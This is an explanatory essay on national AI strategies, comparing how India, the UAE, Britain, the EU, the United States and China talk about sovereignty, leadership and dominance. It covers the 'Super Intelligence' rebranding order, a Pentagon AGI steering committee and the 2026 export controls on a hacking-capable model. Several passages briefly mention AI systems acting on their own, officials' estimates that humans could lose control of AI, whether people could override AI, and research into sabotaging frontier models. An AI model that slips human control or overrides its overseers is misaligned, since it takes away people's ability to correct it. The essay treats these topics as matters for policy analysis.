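India's government planners wrote their 2018 strategy around the slogan "AI for All". They chose health care, farming, education, cities and transport as priorities, and hoped India could develop solutions for other developing countries. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with about $1.25 billion over five years, and said the mission would "ensure the tech sovereignty of India". By late 2025 the mission was letting start-ups and researchers use about 38,000 AI chips at subsidised prices. Nearly all of the chips were foreign designs, so India decides who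 uses them but does not yet control their supply.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge, argued in January 2026 that medium-sized models could do about 95% of the useful work. Like Putin, he helps govern a country that has no frontier model, and he has concluded that owning one is not decisive. He may well be right about most office and farm work. Neither man's argument covers abilities that only the largest models have, such as Mythos's skill at finding software flaws.

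The UAE has gone furthest in accepting dependence. Its main AI company, G42, began removing Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a very large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies would run much of the computing. The UAE contributes energy, land and money, and gets access to chips it could not make. It has also released its own capable open models, called Falcon, so its aim of being "one of the leading nations" is ambitious but not absurd for a country of about ten million people.

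In early 2026 the UAE and India joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. India was still promising technological sovereignty when it joined. Its officials apparently see no contradiction, since a secure place in another country's supply chain can make a state safer than trying to build everything at home.

### Armed forces are less modest

Britain is the clearest case of a government whose military language differs from its economic language. Clifford's plan is about growth and public services, while the Strategic Defence Review, published in June 2025, calls for a force that "deters, fights, and wins through constant innovation at wartime pace". Its digital targeting web, due in 2027, would let a drone or ship find a target and a different unit strike it within moments. The government promised more than £1 billion for the web and said it wanted an army ten times more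 lethal.

"Wins" here means winning a war alongside NATO allies, probably against Russia. Britain can plan for that without leading the world in AI, because it only needs to be better than one opponent and can rely on American strength.

The EU has less room to make military plans, since its treaties leave national security to each member state. Its AI Act does not cover systems used only for defence. Still, the Apply AI strategy lists defence as one of its industries and supports European command systems, which would reduce reliance on American ones within NATO. India set up a council and a project agency for military AI in 2019, and its defence ministry exhibited 75 AI products for the armed forces in 2022. The IndiaAI Mission does not mention these bodies or the products.

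### What larger comparisons find

Five governments are too few to support a general rule. In the widest recent comparison, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched for strategies from 205 UN member and non-member states and found that 95 had published one. After dropping texts that were not public or not in English, they had 74 national strategies and three regional ones, from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries.

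The researchers read the strategies to build a list of goals, approaches and principles. They then reread each strategy, copied the passages that matched an item on the list, and marked each item 1 if present and 0 if absent.

| Item | Strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Build national capacity | 61 |
| Become an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
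| National security as a goal | 15 |

Four in five strategies therefore aim at leadership, but most of those governments have no prospect of leading the world, so many must mean something smaller. Kenya's 2025 strategy, for example, aims to make the country Africa's leading AI hub. The scoring is binary, so Kenya gets the same score as a government that wants global dominance. The figure therefore shows how common talk of leadership is, but very little about how far ahead governments want to be.

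The low number for national security should also be interpreted cautiously. Faveri and Bhasin point out that governments may put security uses of AI in separate defence documents, as Britain and India do. They also found that EU member states mention national security more often than the Commission does, as one would expect under the EU treaties.

The language rule probably excludes some of the states most relevant to a study of rivalry, including Russia, whose official text is in Russian. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), a study of the Gulf monarchies' strategies, avoided this problem by using professional translators, who put the Arabic texts into English and then back into Arabic to catch errors. The study combined hand coding with a measure of how distinctive each word is to a document. That measure counts a word equally whether it appears in a title, a description or a recommendation,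 so it can identify a country's favourite subjects more reliably than its intentions.

Plans and budgets would be a better guide to intentions. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) collected both alongside each main strategy, and classified Britain's approach as market-led, Denmark's as rights-based and India's as mixed.

### Who speaks of winning?

States unable to win the AI race mostly speak of sovereignty, adoption or a place in the supply chain. All five governments want to spread AI through their economies, and four of them worry openly about relying on foreign AI. The UAE does not voice this worry, perhaps because it expects its money and energy to keep it useful to the United States.

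Strong states also want to adopt AI and avoid depending on others for it. China's recent economic plans stress both aims, and the clause in NSPM-11 against switching AI off suggests that Trump, like Putin, fears being cut off.

The first half of the theory is weaker. Von der Leyen spoke of a race for global leadership when the EU was well behind. On 19 November 2026, after meeting Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, Putin said that Russia has a global advantage in AI, RT reported. Russia's small share of the world's computing power does little to support that claim, and a week later he told the Sberbank conference what the country must do to reach a leading position. He may have meant the first statement mainly for the two presidents.

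The theory works better for dominance than for leadership. Among the governments compared here, only the American one has declared dominance over all others as its policy. Yet the US lead was about as large under Biden as under Trump, and Biden wrote instead of "leadership", with allies and common rules. A strong position makes a promise of dominance plausible, but whether a government makes that promise depends on who is in office.

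## Do the documents say what a state would do after winning?

The American and Chinese documents explain how to gain and keep a lead in AI, but neither set describes what the government would do once that lead was secure. The table shows how close each set comes to doing so on four points.

| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| When would the lead be secure? | No date; the advantage must be "enduring" | Targets for 2030 in AI and for mid-century in the armed forces, with nothing on what follows |
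| What would limit its use? | US law, including limits on surveillance and censorship | A general promise never to seek hegemony |
| What could rivals expect? | To go without the best American technology | An equal right to develop AI |
| Would the race end? | No answer | No answer, though Beijing denies being in an arms race |

The AI Action Plan promises that winning will bring "a new golden age" and lists benefits for Americans. It does not say whether the United States would then relax its chip controls, or what the country would do if China kept trying to catch up. David Sacks named a market share that would count as victory, but did not say what would change once American companies reached it. Trump named no adversary in NSPM-11, so a foreign government cannot tell from the text how it might stop being treated as one.

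China's government made a broader promise in its 2019 defence white paper, saying that China would never threaten another country or seek a sphere of influence, however it developed. This comes closest to a rule for how a country should behave after becoming stronger. But it is about Chinese power in general and, like Beijing's promises on military AI, does not cover Taiwan.

Some of the missing plans may be in the classified annexes to the American documents, or in Chinese papers that Beijing has never disclosed. A plan to coerce a weakened rival would almost certainly be secret, so the lack of public war plans is very weak evidence that none exist. Limits and offers, however, reassure only those who know about them. Officials could share them privately, perhaps through the AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026, but that would not reassure other countries.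 The lack of public limits is therefore fairly good evidence that neither government has committed itself to any.

A leading state can publish its terms, as the United States did in 1946, but the AI documents contain no equivalent. At the time, only the United States had the atomic bomb, and it offered to give up its weapons once an international authority controlled the technology. The Soviet Union rejected the offer, known as the Baruch Plan, and historians still argue about how sincere it was.

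### Calling all AI "Super Intelligence"

Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. A government that expected to build one would need a plan for controlling it as well as using it. Since autumn 2026, however, readers have been able to infer very little from the word about what the US government expects.

On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". It applies to new letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and does not change existing laws, regulations or contracts. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI. The legal definition is a machine-based system that makes predictions,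 recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set, so the new term also applies to software that recommends films.

Trump had told the UN General Assembly a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then let his followers on Truth Social, his social network, choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The order gave Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress, so the term could still gain a distinct meaning.

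The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November but said that the office's mission was unchanged and existing programmes would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. The term may not even express an aspiration, since the order does not tell anyone to build AI that surpasses people. The order has also made it harder to search official documents for plans to build such AI, because the phrase now appears in texts about school lessons and office software.

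### Who is planning for AI more capable than people?

The strategy documents say very little about what a state would do after winning. None of the eleven orders with deadlines in NSPM-11 is about AI that surpasses people. Biden came somewhat closer in NSM-25, when he asked for tests of whether models could automate the development of other dangerous models. China's national plans mention general AI in only a few phrases.

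Some officials are more worried than the documents suggest. In a September 2026 survey, dozens of current and former US officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*). Nearly half of respondents had worked for the Defense Department.

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to think about it. The defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Its co-chairs are the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior officer. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must:

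- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI "more advanced than any existing" system, including artificial general intelligence (AGI);
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from AI agents to chips modelled on the brain;
- assess how adversaries may use AI, and whether they are pursuing AGI;
- study what advanced AI would do to the department's networks and its future commanders;
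- draw up a strategy for adoption, with guardrails that preserve human decisions "to the extent practical" and an assessment of whether people could override the AI;
- develop ways to defend against an adversary's use of AGI.

None of this covers what the United States would do to other countries if it had AGI first. Congress treated an American AGI as something to adopt carefully and a foreign one as a threat. It also left AGI undefined, so the committee can decide how ambitiously to define it. Senator Mike Rounds had proposed a more direct name, the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, in a bill he introduced that July (U.S. Senate, 2025).

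The committee may achieve little. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found in *The NDAA* that, as of 30 June 2026, no public document showed that the Pentagon had set it up, although the law does not require an announcement. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and asked it to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before it has to report. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon has used such committees to make progress on software and autonomous systems, but that others have existed mainly to satisfy Congress.

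Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, is a member of the committee by law, but he did not mention it or AGI when he described the department's AI work to a House subcommittee in May. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) said he wanted American troops equipped "not just to compete, but to prevail".

Senator Jim Banks has tried to keep the committee on the Pentagon's agenda. In March he wrote to Hegseth to ask for a briefing within 60 days. According to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026), he also suggested subjects to study, including China's most influential people in AI and what sabotage of frontier models might look like. Research on sabotage could help protect American models or attack Chinese ones.

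### A Manhattan Project for general AI

The most explicit American call to race for AGI came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created to study relations with China. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, published in November 2024, recommended above all a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. The commission expected AGI to "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". It wanted Congress to fund AI and data centre companies through long contracts, and the Pentagon to treat the project as a national priority.

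The commission was clear about who should have AGI and how urgently, but its recommendation covers only "acquiring" the technology, not whether the government would then share it, use it against China or keep it in reserve.

Critics also questioned the reason for hurrying. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a freelance journalist's post from the same day, called the evidence for a militarised race "threadbare". Public evidence that China was racing was thin at the time. The clearest sign at the national level was one sentence from a Politburo meeting in April 2023.

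The commission was still promoting its idea in February 2025, when its vice chair and another commissioner discussed it with Axios (2025). Congress later settled for the steering committee. Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, and the White House declared in the mission's founding order that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. But AGI is not one of the mission's six priority fields.

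### A real lead: Mythos and hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic, an American company, gained the kind of lead that the documents describe in the abstract. Chinese security firms apparently had nothing to match the hacking skill of its Mythos Preview model, and Anthropic restricted access to the model. The US government's response over the next three months is the best available test of what it does with an advantage.

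**Voluntary access, 2 June.** Trump's first formal step was Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it is about cyber defence. It gave officials 30 days to prioritise protecting government systems and to form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would coordinate finding flaws and releasing fixes. The order also sought to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities better access to security tools.

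For the most capable models, Trump wanted a voluntary scheme within 60 days:

1. The NSA sets a threshold for hacking ability, using classified tests.
2. A developer can ask the government whether its new model is above the threshold.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

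Trump added that this part of the order did not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models. Analysts at Fudan University wrote that early drafts had included a longer, stricter review, and that officials such as Sacks did not want safety checks to become a requirement for government approval.

The order is much vaguer about attack. It set a US policy to "cultivate America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities", which could include offensive ones. It left the rules for government use of a model during those 30 days to the later scheme, so it does not settle whether the NSA could use that time to look for flaws in foreign systems.

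Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were now under export controls. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported that the company responded by switching off both models for everyone. According to press reports that the Fudan analysts cite, the Commerce Department feared that military or intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would get hold of the models.

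Lutnick relied on export law rather than Trump's order, so he did not formally break the promise about licensing. But two models had become unavailable because the government had not licensed their use by foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this an escalation and advised developers to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality.

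The controls lasted eighteen days, until 30 June. Anthropic first received partial permission to bring back Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Lutnick then withdrew the controls completely, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards while the controls were in place. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to make sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, though researchers do not normally use that word for serving one country's interests.

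The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its newest products overnight, so it had a strong reason to agree to any request, even one described as voluntary.

The NSA reportedly kept using the earlier Mythos Preview throughout, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Fudan analysts explain that the Commerce Department worried about the model's abilities leaking abroad, while the NSA valued them for cyber operations. Whether those operations were defensive or offensive is secret.

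| Step | Closest instruction in the documents | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary early access | AI Action Plan: test frontier models for security risks, and avoid burdensome rules | Well |
| Export controls | AI Action Plan: deny adversaries advanced technology, and share it with allies | Poorly, because allies lost access too |
| Withdrawal | AI Action Plan: get the world to use American AI | Well |
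| NSA use | NSPM-11: adopt the best models quickly, with exceptions for disfavoured suppliers | Well, as far as outsiders can tell |

The export controls are the most revealing step because the documents did not predict them. The controls treated a British bank and a Chinese army unit the same way, although the AI Action Plan offers American technology to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". A week earlier, Trump had ordered agencies to make sure that no company could switch off an AI system American personnel depend on, but his government then caused a company to do that to foreign customers who depended on its systems. The episode gives other countries a practical reason to prefer a downloaded Chinese model.

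It was also short, and the US government settled for safeguards rather than keeping the models in the country. In its public steps, the government neither asked China for anything nor offered it anything. In this case it used its lead to fix its own systems first and to give its main eavesdropping agency a better tool, and after some hesitation it let the company resume sales. A lead in hacking is narrow, though, and other developers can catch up. The government might be much less willing to share an advantage it expected to last.

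### Is dominance a plan to prevail over everyone?

The documents do not describe what a state would do after winning, so readers have interpreted the word "dominance" for themselves. Some take it to mean preparing for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals.

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the research institute RAND describe how such a lead might arise. One of their five problems is that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim could not retaliate. The other four are a broad shift in national power, help for amateurs who want to build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability caused by the race itself.

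Mitre and Predd do not predict a wonder weapon. They note that new technology has rarely decided a military contest by itself, and that how well armed forces adopt it usually matters more. They also warn that a policy for one of the problems can make another worse. For example, rushing to build a wonder weapon could tempt a frightened rival to strike first.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang build a doctrine on that fear in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state sought AI supremacy, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, first by spying and hacking and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI because China could easily detect it and would have good reason to attack it.

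The nuclear comparison has a serious weakness. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, but under the AI version, a state has to attack first, on uncertain intelligence about how close its rival is to success. It might act too late, or start a war over a project that would have failed anyway. Bombing the project may not stop it, because a developer can keep copies of a model in several places and its researchers will remember their methods.

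However, Stanley told Congress that Iran aimed drones and missiles at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the 2026 war. These attacks make the last resort in *Superintelligence Strategy* look less far-fetched, but they don't show that a state would attack to stop a superintelligence, because Iran was retaliating in a conflict that had already begun.

The American documents support this reading mostly through phrases such as "decisive and enduring" and "unquestioned and unchallenged". The spending and the instructions fit it less well. Stanley said that the Pentagon must use commercial AI and not compete with it. The Pentagon's largest planned computing centre would train models on classified data and have at least 100 megawatts of computing, which is modest by the standards of the leading AI companies. A government that was secretly building the winning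 system would probably want far more.

Stanley's example of dominance was the campaign against Iran. He said AI software had helped American forces hit more than 13,000 targets within weeks and had cut targeting time "from days into seconds". That is a large advantage over a much weaker enemy. Prevailing over China would be much harder, because China would still have its missiles and nuclear weapons.

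### Dominance as industrial policy

A more ordinary explanation is that "dominance" is a grand name for helping American companies. This fits the AI Action Plan, since its largest group of actions is about the economy and officials have measured success by market share. Trump also uses the word in orders that have little to do with war. He began a December 2025 order aimed at US states' own AI laws by writing that leadership would promote "dominance across many domains" (Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). Even in the case of Mythos, the White House lists the removal of Biden's AI rules among the president's achievements and promises that the country will continue "to dominate globally" (*President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)).

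But an industrial policy would not have cut off every foreign customer of a leading American company on 12 June. It also does not explain why the same president promised military overmatch in NSPM-11, since that promise has no obvious commercial purpose.

Helping industry can also be part of preparing for conflict. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend more chip production at home and a secure supply of drones, partly because a war over Taiwan could cut American companies off from their main source of advanced chips. A new chip factory in Arizona would look the same whether the aim was to help industry or to prepare for conflict. The difference would show in how a government acted when sales and security conflicted. In June 2026, security took priority for eighteen days.

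### Does talk of a race create one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, is more concerned with what the language does than with what its authors intend. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that Americans have asserted a race with China to superintelligence on weak evidence, and that the assertion could bring the race about. The process he fears goes roughly like this:

1. American officials and companies announce that China is racing to build superintelligence.
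2. Washington spends more, regulates less and restricts Chinese access to technology.
3. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is seeking supremacy, and speed up their own work.
4. Americans take the Chinese response as proof that they were right.

The first two steps are easy to find in the record. The commission called for a race in 2024, and in 2026 Sacks used the success of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, to argue against regulation. There is also some evidence of the third step. The Fudan analysts, referring to NSPM-11, wrote that when one country speeds up its military use of AI, others are likely to adjust and feel pressure to catch up. The analysts are scholars and do not speak for the Chinese government.

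One objection is that the competition does not depend on the documents' language. China already wanted to lead in AI in 2017, before any of these American documents appeared, and its State Council justified that aim by pointing to what other developed countries were doing. Chip controls and the sudden loss of Anthropic's models probably matter more to Beijing than wording does. Milder wording would have changed little if the United States had still kept its best chips from China.

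Another objection is that the evidence on China has changed. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to "win superiority" in AI, and general AI appeared in a five-year plan for the first time in 2026. These facts could mean that the race was always real, or they could be the reaction Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which.

His argument also fits the other two readings. A president who only wanted to sell more chips could still alarm Beijing by calling it dominance, and Chinese planners who cannot see the classified annexes have good reason to assume the worst. The steering committee must report by 31 January 2027 on whether America's adversaries are pursuing AGI, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The case for calling the race a fiction will be much weaker if that part gives evidence of a Chinese programme, but if it only repeats that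 China is racing, it will be another example of the first step.
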